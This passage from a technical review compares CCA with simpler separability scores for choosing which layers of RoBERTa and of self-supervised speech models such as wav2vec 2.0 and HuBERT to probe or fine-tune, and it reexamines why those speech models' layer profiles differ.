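where m is the distance between the means and s² is the within-class variance along that line. The noise in all other directions drops out. CCA, by contrast, depends on q = dᵀW⁻¹d. The inverse of the within-class covariance lets it tilt its weights away from the line between the means, towards directions with less noise.

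The earlier example of layers A and B, which differ only in the noise of the second unit, shows how much this can matter. In the last column, that unit's output in layer B is multiplied by ten.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer B, second unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Best accuracy | 61% | 85% | 85% |
| ν | 6.9 | 6.0 | 0.47 |

ν barely registers the difference between A and B, because most of the line between the means runs along the noisy first unit. A classifier that used only the position of each input along this line would be about 61% accurate on either layer, and it is this kind of classifier whose accuracy ν predicts. In the last column ν falls to a twelfth of its value although no linear classifier has gained anything. Xie and colleagues call both measures scale invariant. For ν this is true only if every unit is rescaled by the same factor.

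With more than two classes, ν adds up one such ratio for each direction in which the means differ, and the direction with the least separation can dominate the sum. For example, if the within-class variance in a three-class task is 1 in every direction, and the between-class variance is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along the other, ν is 34. Raising the 0.01 to 0.04 cuts ν to 8.7, while the mean canonical correlation rises only from 0.40 to 0.45. This sensitivity may have hurt ν's performance on MNLI, the only task with three classes.

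ν's disadvantage in the table of correlations may have another, less interesting cause. The reported figures are ordinary Pearson correlations, which reward a measure for being linearly related to the probing score as well as for ordering the layers correctly. Take three layers with balanced Gaussian classes and equal noise in all directions, and let ν be 2, 8 and 32. The best accuracies are 69%, 60% and 55%, and the canonical correlations are 0.45, 0.24 and 0.12. Both measures rank the layers perfectly, yet the Pearson correlation with accuracy is above 0.999 for CCA and only −0.87 for ν. Xie and colleagues did not report rank correlations, so it is unclear how much of CCA's lead comes from better ordering.

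### Two measures that did worse

Effective rank estimates how many directions the representations of a class occupy. For each class, one stacks the representations into a matrix, takes its singular values σᵢ and computes

(Σᵢ σᵢ)² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

A matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k. Xie and colleagues averaged the effective rank over the classes. On CoLA this measure did slightly better than ν, but on MNLI and QNLI it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between layers. They attribute this to effective rank measuring only the spread within each class, which can be small even when two classes overlap.

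They also tried mutual information, which measures how much knowing one discrete variable reduces uncertainty about another. Because the representations are continuous, they first grouped them into clusters with k-means. They then assigned each input in a held-out tenth of the sample to its nearest cluster and computed the mutual information between clusters and labels. Even after extensive tuning, all the values were close to zero and hardly differed between layers.

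Xie and colleagues blame the difficulty of unsupervised learning, since k-means doesn't use the labels. It chooses clusters to reduce the total squared distance to the cluster centers, so it tends to split the inputs along whatever varies most in the layer. In a language model, that could be the topic or length of a sentence. In layer B, k-means would split the inputs along the noisy first unit and miss nearly all of the class difference. ν uses the labels to find the class means, and CCA also uses them to weight each direction.

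### Is CCA too much trouble?

Despite these results, Xie and colleagues recommended ν. They argued that CCA is more involved to compute because it depends on ridge terms, which have to be chosen by cross-validation. They conceded that fitting the projections takes as little computation as calculating ν.

The objection is therefore about convenience, since running the network takes most of the computation with either measure. ν does not work with far fewer inputs either. On SST-2, its curve across the layers was nearly the same with 5,000, 20,000 and 40,000 sentences, but unreliable with 200.

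ν also involves a choice of its own, namely how to turn a sequence of tokens into one vector. When Xie and colleagues used the CLS token instead of the average, ν on SST-2 stayed below 50 in most layers but jumped above 500 in a couple of them. They had settled on averages before seeing any task results, so this choice did not bias their comparison. Someone applying ν to a new model would still have to make it.

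The ridge term, meanwhile, can be set by a formula. Research on transfer learning has a measure called the H-score, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2019 for judging how well a pretrained model suits a new task:

H = trace(T⁻¹B)

T and B are the total and between-class covariances, as before. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the H-score is the sum of the squared canonical correlations between a layer and its labels.

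Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, found that the H-score had a poor reputation mainly because of badly estimated covariance matrices. In a simulation with 1,000 features and ten classes, small samples inflated it to about 75 times its true value. Their remedy replaces T with (1 − α)T + ασI, where σ is the average variance of the features, and multiplies B by 1 − α. Dividing through by 1 − α shows that this is the same as adding a ridge term of

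ε₁ = ασ / (1 − α)

A closed-form expression gives α from the data, with no cross-validation. Since σ grows with the layer's activations, the ridge term adjusts to each layer's scale, unlike a fixed ε₁. In the simulation, the corrected score stayed close to the true one even in small samples. The correction also improved the H-score's correlation with fine-tuning results by up to 0.8 in their experiments on image models and graph networks.

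Garbas, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *TransformerRanker*, applied the method to text models. Their tool ranks whole models by their predicted performance after fine-tuning. On 100,000 representations with 1,024 units each, the size used in RoBERTa-large, their H-score took 1.44 seconds on a CPU and 0.20 seconds on a GPU. Scoring all 24 layers would therefore take about 35 seconds on the CPU. Running the text through the network took most of the total time. Averaged over six tasks, the H-score's Pearson correlation with the fine-tuned results was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a linear probe.

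These scores have succeeded at choosing models, but their record at choosing layers is weaker. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (2021) reports that the original H-score failed in most of 15 layer-selection experiments on image models. Layers in image networks often differ in width, which distorts an uncorrected score. The experiments also used the score to predict the results of transferring a layer, rather than the accuracy of a probe on frozen representations. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, argue that the usual benchmarks for such scores are fundamentally flawed and make the scores look better than they are.

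So convenience was a reasonable argument for ν in 2022 but is a weak one now. CCA with a formula for its ridge term needs no more tuning than ν and can detect class differences that ν misses. ν's one remaining practical advantage is that Xie and colleagues tested it on unbalanced data, whereas they drew only balanced samples for CCA. When only 10% of a sample of 20,000 SST-2 sentences were negative, the absolute correlation between ν and probing performance was still above 0.85.

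### Fine-tuning fewer layers

The purpose of ν was to make fine-tuning more efficient. Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a new task, normally by attaching a classifier to the top layer and updating every layer. For each task, Xie and colleagues picked the layer with the lowest ν and tried several ways of training only part of RoBERTa-large. The table gives results averaged over five random seeds, using the same performance measures as before.

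| Task | Chosen layer | Train only that layer | Train only layer 24 | Train up to the chosen layer, discard the rest | Train all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 18 | 0.619 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.699 |
| MNLI | 14 | 0.891 | 0.820 | 0.886 | 0.906 |
| MRPC | 14 | 0.925 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| QNLI | 13 | 0.934 | 0.866 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| QQP | 14 | 0.885 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| SST-2 | 16 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

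When they trained only one layer, they left the classifier at the top, so the later layers still processed the trained layer's output. Training the chosen layer this way beat training the top layer on every task and came within about 1.5 points of full fine-tuning on every task except CoLA.

Discarding the layers above the chosen one saves time in training and use. On MNLI, one pass over the training data took 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 2 hours 30 minutes, and evaluation took 31 seconds instead of 50. The model shrank from 355 million to 229 million parameters. Training only the layers above the chosen one took 1 hour 30 minutes per pass but left the evaluation time unchanged.

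The gains were larger with adapters, which are small networks inserted into the layers and trained while the original weights stay fixed. With one adapted layer, accuracy on MNLI was 0.890 at the chosen layer and 0.570 at the top layer. Adapting three layers raised accuracy to 0.898 with 12% of the usual trainable parameters, while adapting all layers gave 0.908.

Beating the top layer is a weak test, however, because any layer near the middle might do so. Xie and colleagues therefore also trained layer 13, the middle layer, on CoLA and SST-2, where the layers selected using ν were higher up. They write that the selected layer always did better, though not by much, but their fine-tuning figures show it ahead in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in one and behind in two. Most of the gaps on CoLA were smaller than the variation between random seeds. With adapters on three layers, the middle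 of the network did better on CoLA, at 0.621 against 0.588.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding the top layer, which doesn't require computing any score. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the selection with CCA. Because CCA followed the probing curve more closely, using it would probably have led to layers nearer the best probing layer. But the best layer to probe may not be the best layer to train, and the comparison with layer 13 suggests that moving the choice by a few layers changes the result very little.

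Xie and colleagues also tested DeBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model from Microsoft. On five of the tasks, layers with low ν again tended to have high probing scores, but ν failed on SST-2, where the negative correlation disappeared. Selecting by ν gave the last layer there, so they left SST-2 out of the fine-tuning experiments with this model. On MNLI, training the middle layer gave 0.872, and training layer 10, the one selected using ν, gave 0.866.

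They suggest that layers may separate the SST-2 classes well despite a large within-class spread. Layer B and concentric rings both have this property, but CCA would detect it only in layer B. Computing CCA on DeBERTa's representations would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison of CCA with probes covers only RoBERTa-large.

### Neighbouring layers are not independent observations

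A correlation of 0.98 over 24 points is weaker evidence here than it would normally be, because the points are consecutive layers of one network. Each transformer layer adds an update to the output of the previous layer, so neighbouring representations are similar, and both the probing scores and the CCA scores change gradually with depth. Two smooth curves that rise towards the middle layers and then fall will correlate strongly even if they have that shape for different reasons.

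Suppose probing performance follows a parabola over the 24 layers, with its peak at layer 14. Another parabola that peaks at layer 16 would correlate with it at 0.92, and one that peaks at layer 18 would reach 0.82. A score based only on how close each layer is to the middle of the network, without using any data, would reach 0.90. Real curves are less regular than parabolas, but by this comparison ν's correlations of around 0.9 are not impressive. A rough match in shape is less likely to produce CCA's correlations, which are 0.977 or higher on every task except MRPC.

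A standard approximation for two series in which neighbouring values correlate replaces the number of points n by

n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. If both were 0.8, the 24 layers would count as about five independent observations. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.977 would then run from roughly 0.69 to almost 1, instead of from 0.95 to 0.99. The approximation is crude with so few points, but it shows that the third decimal place in the table means little.

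The agreement between tasks is better evidence for CCA, which beat ν on all six. This would happen once in 64 trials if each task were a fair coin toss, but the tasks are not fully independent, since they share a network and some are similar. Testing the same measures on more models would add more information than testing them on more layers.

The correlation over all 24 layers is also not quite the right measure for someone choosing a layer, because much of it comes from distinguishing poor layers at the ends of the network from good ones in the middle. They need to know how much performance they would lose by using the layer with the best score instead of the one with the best probe.

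### Newer language models

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, measured this loss, though for a relative of ν and not for CCA. They wanted to predict from a model's representation of a question whether some language model would answer it correctly, so that each question could go to a suitable model. They took the representations from six recent open models of the Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and Nemotron families. Their score for a layer was Fisher separability:

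J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (trace Σ₀ + trace Σ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations of questions answered correctly and incorrectly, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances within those two classes. J divides by the total noise in the layer, whereas ν counts only the noise along the line between the means. J rises from 0.07 for layer A to 0.14 for layer B, but it would rise just as much if B's quieter unit were one on which the classes did not differ.

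They paired each of the six models with three groups of target models, which gave 18 cases. They scored linear probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. J was the best or joint best of the simple selection rules in 16 cases. In every case, the layer it chose came within about 0.001 of the AUC from an exhaustive search over probes.

Choosing a layer at random did almost as well. The layer chosen by J had an average AUC only about 0.007 higher, and the largest gap was 0.02. Varshney and colleagues considered only the upper half of each network, where most layers were evidently good enough. They also tested effective dimensionality, which, like effective rank, measures how widely the representations spread. It ignores the labels, and for the largest Qwen model it once chose a layer that was worse than random. This fits the weak results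 for effective rank on RoBERTa.

*Emotion2Skill* (2026) uses a similar ratio of between-class to within-class variance to examine layers of Qwen3 models. It justifies the ratio by assuming that the noise is equal in all directions and the same for every class. Under this assumption, ν and CCA would rank layers identically on a two-class task. The paper also notes that the error of the best linear classifier depends on distances computed with the inverse covariance, which the ratio leaves out.

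Several other studies found flat, smooth curves across the layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect signs of false answers. The probes' AUC rose gradually to about 0.91 near layer 14, and a class separation ratio levelled off at around the same depth. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) ranks layers with the same formula as J but adds a penalty for similarity, because the top-ranked layers tend to be neighbours with largely redundant information.

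Such plateaus make the choice of a single best layer unstable even when the overall ranking is good. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used cross-validation to choose among eight adjacent layers for predicting whether a model would solve a programming task. Across 50 random splits of 444 tasks, cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. If the layer with the best probe changes from one split to the next, no score can identify the best layer reliably, but a user loses little by picking any of these layers.

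Some researchers now skip the separate score and instead run a probe on every layer, using one that takes very little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for all 32 layers of a model with a mass-mean probe, which in its simplest form uses the difference between the two class means as its weights. The probe needs no gradient training, and cross-validation gives its held-out AUC directly. In this simple form, like ν, it would miss most of the class difference in layer B. The study also plots logistic regression results for each layer as a check, and a large gap between the two curves would reveal such a case.

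## Eleven speech models scored for phones and words

Xie and colleagues studied a single network, comparing CCA with probes trained on the same labels. In the same year, Pasad and colleagues scored the layers of eleven speech models for how well they encode speech sounds and words. For some of the models, they also checked whether these scores predicted how well a layer would work for other tasks, such as identifying what someone wants from a voice assistant.

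### How the models learn from unlabelled speech

A self-supervised speech model learns from recordings without transcripts or other labels. In most of these models, seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a sequence of frames, each a vector that covers about 25 milliseconds. Transformer layers, 12 in the smaller "Base" models and 24 in the "Large" ones, then update every frame using the rest of the recording. During training, developers hide stretches of the sequence, and the model learns to recover them, with the recording itself supplying the right answers.

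The models differ mainly in what they learn to predict. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 learns to tell the correct target for a hidden frame from wrong ones. The targets come from the output of the convolutional layers, so they stay close to the raw sound. HuBERT, also from Facebook, learns to predict which cluster a hidden frame belongs to. The clusters come from standard acoustic features in the first round of training and from a middle layer of the first-round model in the next. Microsoft's WavLM predicts clusters taken from HuBERT, but its input recordings have added noise or overlapping voices.

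Pasad and colleagues studied both sizes of these three models. They also studied XLSR-53, which was trained like wav2vec 2.0 but on 53 languages, and four models trained on speech paired with images or lip movements.

### Turning speech into rows and labels

CCA requires each row on one side to match a row on the other. To measure how closely a layer follows the sound itself, Pasad and colleagues paired the layer's output for each frame with 80 mel filter bank values, which give the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. The two kinds of frame come at different rates, so the researchers averaged or dropped values until the frames lined up.

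Each phone or word spans many frames, so Pasad and colleagues averaged frames to get one vector per phone or word. The Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a transcript to its recording, marks where each one starts and ends. For a phone, they averaged only the middle third of the segment, because neighbouring sounds affect how its edges are pronounced. For a word, they averaged all the frames. The samples described earlier contain about 180 examples of each phone but only 14 of each word. They coded the labels as one-hot vectors and computed PWCCA between these and the averaged vectors from every layer, using held-out data.

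PWCCA takes its weights from one side only, and the choice of side matters here. Pasad's formula takes them from the speech representation, but Pasad notes that the original implementation uses whichever side has fewer dimensions. A layer has 768 or 1,024 units, so in that implementation the weights would come from the 39 phones, the 500 words or the 80 filter bank values.

With one-hot labels and equal classes, the weights then have a simple form. Each canonical direction gives every class a score s, and the weight of the direction is proportional to

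|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_C|

when the squares of the scores add up to one. A direction that separates the 15 English vowels from the 24 consonants gets a weight of about 6.1. One that only tells "m" from "n" gets 1.4. The score therefore favours broad distinctions between phones over narrow ones, but it does not penalise a direction for being faint in the layer. This removes the earlier worry that PWCCA would ignore faint directions that a linear probe can use. The worry returns if the weights come from the layer.

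The group's first study of this kind, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), used different methods and examined only wav2vec 2.0. It used PWCCA for filter bank values and word embeddings, taking the weights from each side in turn and averaging the two results. For phone and word labels it used mutual information, after grouping the representations into 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words. The same method gave Xie and colleagues values near zero on RoBERTa, but it worked on speech, perhaps because phone identity accounts for much of the variation between short stretches of sound, so k-means finds it without labels.

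### Where phones and words peak

In wav2vec 2.0 and XLSR-53, both the phone score and the word score peak in the middle layers and drop sharply in the highest ones. In HuBERT and WavLM, the scores peak in higher layers, and the phone score is best in the final ones. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that wav2vec 2.0 scored highest on several properties of words at layers 5 to 7 of the Base model and 8 to 11 of the Large one.

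Layer-to-layer CCA suggests why information about phones and words declines in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0. In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer with the output of the convolutional layers. The similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, as if the later layers were rebuilding the input. This fits the model's training, in which the targets come from the convolutional output. In HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets come from a deeper layer, the rise at the end is smaller. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, later traced the difference to HuBERT's repeated rounds of training, although the targets had seemed a sufficient explanation until then.

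A layer can also score well on a property without any training, as the random digit-recognition network in Alain and Bengio's experiments did. Pasad and colleagues therefore scored networks with the same architecture and random weights. The representations in these networks changed little from one transformer layer to the next, so the architecture alone does not produce the peaks. In the convolutional layers, similarity to the filter bank values did vary with depth, presumably because convolution resembles the filtering used to compute those values. But the similarity stayed as low as the lowest scores in the trained models.

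In the trained models, the last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers correlated strongly with the filter bank values. On this basis, the 2021 study suggested that wav2vec 2.0 might work just as well with those values as its input. Pasad cites later work that replaced the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with a much lighter module fed by filter bank values, and reached comparable performance.

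The top layers of wav2vec 2.0 held little information about phones and words, and layer-to-layer CCA showed that they changed most during fine-tuning for speech recognition. Pasad and colleagues predicted that these layers' pretrained weights would be a poor starting point, so they reset the top one to three layers of the Base model to random values before fine-tuning it.

| Labelled speech | Layers reset | Word error rate, standard | Word error rate, with reset |
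|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3% | 10.9% |

They chose the number of layers on separate development data. The gain is large only with ten minutes of speech, when the model has few examples for correcting poor initial weights.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

Pasad and colleagues tested whether developers could use the scores for phones and words to choose a layer. They froze wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, trained a prediction model on one layer at a time, and compared the results with the scores. The table gives the set-up Pasad describes for the four tasks.

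| Task | Output | Training speech | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone recognition | Sequence of phones | 100 hours of audiobooks | Linear map applied to each frame |
| Speech recognition | Text | 100 hours of audiobooks | Two-layer recurrent network |
| Intent classification | Action, object and location in a spoken command | 15 hours of commands | Linear classifier on the average frame |
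| Scenario classification | One of 18 kinds of request | 85 hours of requests | Linear classifier on the average frame |

This is a harder test of CCA than the RoBERTa experiment, because a score for distinguishing 500 words in audiobooks has to predict how well a classifier identifies the purpose of a spoken command. Even phone recognition differs from what the phone score measures, because a recogniser has to find the boundaries between phones, whereas the forced aligner had already supplied them for CCA.

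Pasad and colleagues compared the word score with a measure that comes from the task itself. Developers often avoid choosing a layer by feeding the prediction model a weighted sum of all layers,

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_Lh_L

and learning the weights w along with the rest of the model. It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign of a useful layer. Over ten combinations of task and model, however, the mean rank correlation between these weights and the performance of the individual layers was only 0.66. For the word score it was 0.90, although CCA never used the labels of the tasks.

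The weights may do badly because neighbouring layers are similar. If layers 7 and 8 hold nearly the same information, training can give most of the weight to either, or split it between them, without affecting the predictions. The weights also depend on the size of each layer's activations, since a layer with small activations needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. CCA scores each layer separately and has neither problem.

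The objection raised about RoBERTa, that any two smooth curves with a similar hump will agree, also applies to a rank correlation of 0.90 across neighbouring layers. It is weaker here because the models peak at different depths. If performance in a 12-layer model peaks at layer 10 and falls off evenly on either side, ranking the layers by closeness to the middle gives a rank correlation with performance of only 0.14. That ranking could do well on wav2vec 2.0 but not on a model that peaks in a late layer, whereas the CCA score tracks where each model peaks.

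The scores were more useful for choosing a layer on tasks that involve meaning. For intent and scenario classification, the best layer was always among the top three by word score. For phone and speech recognition, it was among the top six by both the phone score and the word score. In a 12-layer model, a shortlist of three reduces the number of training runs by three quarters. A shortlist of six reduces it by only half, and six layers chosen at random would include the best one half the time.

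On most tasks, the best single layer did at least as well as the weighted sum of all layers. A weighted sum can reproduce any single layer by giving it all the weight, so the extra layers evidently added little that the prediction model could use. Picking the best of many runs also gives the single layer a slight advantage through luck. Even so, the result makes a shortlist of layers worthwhile. The best layer was never one of the last two layers, so the final layer, which is commonly used, was never the best choice.

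### A good score and a failed recogniser

Layers 22 and 24 of the Large wav2vec 2.0 did not fit the pattern. When Pasad and colleagues trained speech recognisers on these layers, training did not converge, even though both layers had a phone score of about 0.6. Pasad and colleagues tested only every other layer of the large models, and these were the last two.

Pasad concludes that performance depends on the prediction model and its training as well as on the representation. This makes sense because CCA whitens the layer first, whereas gradient descent works on the activations as they are. In a simple linear regression, each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error along a direction of variance λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The largest variance in the layer limits η. If η is the inverse of the largest variance and a useful direction has a ten-thousandth of that variance,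 halving the error along that direction takes about 7,000 steps.

Nobody has shown that this caused the problem. The recogniser was a recurrent network trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and so reduces the effect of scaling. The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 are also unusual in other ways. In 2021 Pasad and colleagues found that they often departed from the trend of the layers below, but that this anomaly disappeared when parts of the input were hidden, as in training, and only those parts were analysed. Whitening the activations of layers 22 and 24 before training the recogniser would show whether their scaling was the cause.

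Whatever the cause, the case shows a limit to what a phone score can predict. The score measures how well a weighted sum of units can tell phones apart once someone has cut the recording into segments and averaged the frames. A speech recogniser must also find where each sound begins and turn the sequence into spelling, and a particular training run has to find weights that do this.

Pasad repeated the test in 2025 with six models, adding both sizes of data2vec, which learns to reproduce the average of several upper layers of a slowly updated copy of itself. This time she pooled the layers of all the models to test whether a score means the same thing in different networks. The word score still rose steadily with performance. The phone score predicted phone and speech recognition less well than the word score, mainly because of data2vec. The phone score still correlated strongly with phone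 recognition within wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. She suggests that data2vec may spread information about a phone over more frames, leaving less of it in the frames where the phone occurs.

The same test included linear classifiers trained to identify the phones and words. Within one model, their accuracy usually tracked task performance well. It was less useful for comparing models, because many layers had equally high accuracy but performed differently on the tasks. For data2vec, word accuracy was nearly perfect in most layers, a pattern that none of the other measures showed. Pasad does not explain this. Part of the reason may be that spread within a class lowers the CCA score even when it causes no classification errors. If so, the CCA score is a poor guide to a probe's accuracy on the same labels but may be a better guide to performance on harder tasks.

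### What a layer encodes about a word

Telling 500 words apart could rest on their sound, their grammar or their meaning. In their 2024 study of ten models, Pasad and colleagues separated these by replacing the one-hot labels with vectors that describe each word:

| Property | Vector for each word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 128 numbers, learned so that words that sound alike have similar vectors | |
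| Part of speech | Share of the word's uses with each of 45 grammatical tags | "light": 52% noun, 41% adjective |
| Meaning | Share of its uses in each of 41 broad senses | "family": 96% group, 4% act |

Scores for pronunciation peaked at lower layers than scores for part of speech and meaning. In the Base models, the same middle layers were best for part of speech and meaning. In the Large models, the score for meaning had a sharper peak. Text models such as BERT tend to encode different linguistic properties in different layers. Pasad and colleagues suggest that speech models have fewer layers available for this because they use most of them to identify sounds.

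The scores for grammar and meaning may partly reflect word identity. Every instance of "light" gets the same vector, whether the speaker means a lamp or a colour, so a layer can score well if its representations identify the word and the fitted mapping links that word to its vector. The formula for random labels gives a rough estimate of this effect, assuming that all instances of a word have the same representation, all words are equally common, and the same words appear in the fitting and test data. Under these assumptions, a layer of 1,024 units could reach an R² of about 0.12 with random vectors for the 8,600 words in the part-of-speech data, and 0.26 for the 4,000 words in the meaning data. Layers that represent a word more consistently would benefit more, which could change which layer scores highest as well as raise the top score. Keeping the test words out of the fitting data would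 prevent this.

Pasad and colleagues checked CCA against three tasks that need no training. For word discrimination, they averaged the frames of each spoken word and judged two to be the same word if the angle between their averages was small enough. For word segmentation, they placed word boundaries where neighbouring frames differed sharply. For sentence similarity, they averaged the frames of each sentence and checked whether the angle between two averages matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

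The type of training affected the profiles across layers much as it affected the CCA scores, but the models ranked differently. WavLM-Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base had similar word scores, yet WavLM was the best model at word discrimination and wav2vec 2.0 the worst. The gap shrank when Pasad and colleagues aligned the two words frame by frame instead of averaging, and almost closed when they trained a small recurrent network on each model's best layer. With that network, average precision (1 is a perfect ranking of the pairs) on telephone conversations was 0.95 for WavLM and 0.93 for wav2vec 2.0, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on filter bank features.

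The angle between two vectors depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. If those directions reflect the speaker's voice, the vectors for two people saying the same word will look different, even if lower-variance directions identify the word perfectly. CCA rescales the directions and learns which ones to use, so it picks up information that a simple comparison misses. A high word score is therefore a better guide to what a trained probe could extract than to how a layer will perform in a search system that compares raw vectors.

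CCA also showed where in a word the information lies. Pasad and colleagues computed the word score from a single frame at one of five positions, and from the average of each quarter of the segment. In every model they analysed, the centre frame, the second quarter and the third quarter each did as well as the average of all frames, while frames near the edges did worse. In word discrimination, the best frames came a little earlier. For wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the second quarter did better than the whole word, which suggests that averaging had diluted the useful frames with less informative ones. For WavLM-Base, however, the whole word did better than any part.

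## Rechecking the speech results: training recipe and choice of CCA variant

wav2vec 2.0 loses information about phones and words in its top layers, while HuBERT keeps most of it. Pasad and colleagues related this difference to what each model learns to predict. But the released models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Later studies changed one part of the training at a time, and Pasad checked whether other versions of CCA give the same profiles.

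### Pseudo-labels and training rounds

Both models learn to identify a pseudo-label for each hidden frame, which is a category assigned by an algorithm instead of a person. For each hidden frame, both minimise a loss of the form

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, e_c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, e_c′)/τ) ]

Here x is the model's output for the frame, e_c is a vector for the correct pseudo-label c, s is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The sum runs over all the candidate labels c′. HuBERT's candidates are all the pseudo-labels, so its loss is an ordinary classification loss. wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive loss, where the candidates are the correct label and 100 others taken from hidden frames of the same recording.

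The models also get their pseudo-labels in different ways. wav2vec 2.0 learns them together with the rest of the model, so they keep changing during training. HuBERT's clusters stay fixed within a training round. Each later round trains a new model from scratch on clusters from the previous round's model.

### Changing the loss but keeping the labels

Huo and Dunbar built cHuBERT, a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels. They trained all their models on 960 hours of English audiobooks. Each HuBERT or cHuBERT training round took 250,000 updates.

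| Model | Loss | Pseudo-labels | Word score across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT and cHuBERT, round 1 | One of each | 100 clusters of acoustic features | Peaks at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then falls steeply |
| HuBERT and cHuBERT, round 2 | One of each | 500 clusters from layer 6 of round-1 HuBERT | Peaks at about 0.66 in layer 9, then falls much less |
| HuBERT, round 3 | Classification | 500 clusters from layer 9 of round-2 HuBERT | Higher peak and higher final layers than in round 2 |
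| wav2vec 2.0, 500,000 updates | Contrastive | Learned during training | Resembles round 1 |

They used PWCCA to score every layer against 39 phones and 500 words, following Pasad and colleagues' held-out procedure. They also scored the layers against speaker identity, averaging all frames in each utterance.

The choice of loss made little difference to any of the three scores within a round, but all three changed between the first and second rounds. After one round, the phone score dropped sharply above layer 9, and the word score was almost as low in the last layer as in the first. After two rounds, the phone score no longer dropped in this way, while the speaker score, which had been highest in the final layers, fell there. A third round lowered the speaker score further and left the phone score about the same.

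The total amount of training does not seem to be the cause, although a second-round model also benefits from the training of the model that supplied its labels. The wav2vec 2.0 model had as many updates as two rounds combined and still behaved like a first-round model. Chance differences between runs are also an unlikely explanation, even though Huo and Dunbar trained each model only once, because both first-round models behaved alike and differed from both second-round models.

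The number of clusters also rose from 100 to 500 between the first two rounds. It stayed at 500 in the third round, when the word score rose again, so the increase cannot explain the whole effect. Both second-round models used labels from the standard HuBERT, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained with the contrastive loss could supply equally good labels for the next round.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that predicting labels that keep changing may hurt wav2vec 2.0, and that starting each round from scratch may help HuBERT. But fixed labels and a fresh start are not enough, since the first-round models had both and their scores still fell. The source of the labels seems to matter most. Clusters of acoustic features do not correspond to phones or words, so the last layers of a first-round model have to turn more abstract information back into details of the sound. Clusters from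 a middle layer already reflect phones and words to some extent, so a model trained to predict them is more likely to keep this information in its last layers.

Research with other probes supports this. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) examined models trained on Dutch. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, linguistic information was richest in the middle layers and declined in the final ones, while second-round HuBERT kept it there. The second-round model also peaked higher than the first-round model on every linguistic property beyond acoustics, even though its labels came from the first-round model.

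*Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tries to get the same benefit without separate rounds. It starts with random pseudo-label categories and updates them during training so that they come closer to the labels a middle layer would give.

### Which interpretation has to change

A training objective consists of a loss and a target. Pasad et al. (2022) linked the layer profiles to the objective as a whole, and Pasad et al. (2024) wrote more specifically that its "form" affects which layers correlate most with properties of words. But in the models they compared, the contrastive loss always came with targets close to the raw sound, and the classification loss with clusters from a deeper layer, so the effects of loss and target cannot be separated. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and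 Prosodic Cues* (2026) similarly points out that comparing HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0 cannot distinguish the effect of the objective from that of switching labels between rounds. It therefore also compares the two rounds of HuBERT after equal numbers of updates.

Huo and Dunbar's experiment rules out the loss as the main reason for the difference between the two models. It supports another suggestion from the 2022 paper, that the layer supplying the targets may matter more than the form of the objective. HuBERT's developers had already found that phone information peaked at a lower layer in their first-round model.

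The profiles measured the layers' content correctly, but one explanation for their pattern was wrong. Huo and Dunbar reproduced the contrast between a model that loses phone and word information near the top and one that keeps it, and their results do not affect the correlations between CCA scores and task performance. More recordings or a better ridge term would not have exposed the mistaken explanation, because the error did not come from the scores.

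*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) found that models trained with the same objective resembled each other more than models with different objectives, and that architecture mattered less. This finding also still stands, because the study compared whole models trained with a range of objectives and did not examine profiles across layers. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to models like HuBERT and to the three properties they scored, and they tested only the Base size.

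### Does a word score measure words?

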